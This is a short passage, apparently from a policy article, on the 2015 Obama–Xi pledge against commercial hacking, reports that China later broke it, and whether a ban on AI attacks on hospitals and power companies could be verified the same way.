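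In an earlier agreement, reached in September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi pledged that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its own companies, and they set up a hotline. Security firms saw Chinese intrusions into American companies decline for a time, but in late 2018 a senior American intelligence official said that China was breaking the pledge. The victims and the firms they hired had studied the break-ins, though nobody had inspected Chinese computers, and Beijing rejected their conclusions. Hospitals and power companies could study an AI attack in the same way. A ban on attacking them, which the two governments have not taken up, might therefore be easier to check than their existing promise about nuclear weapons.
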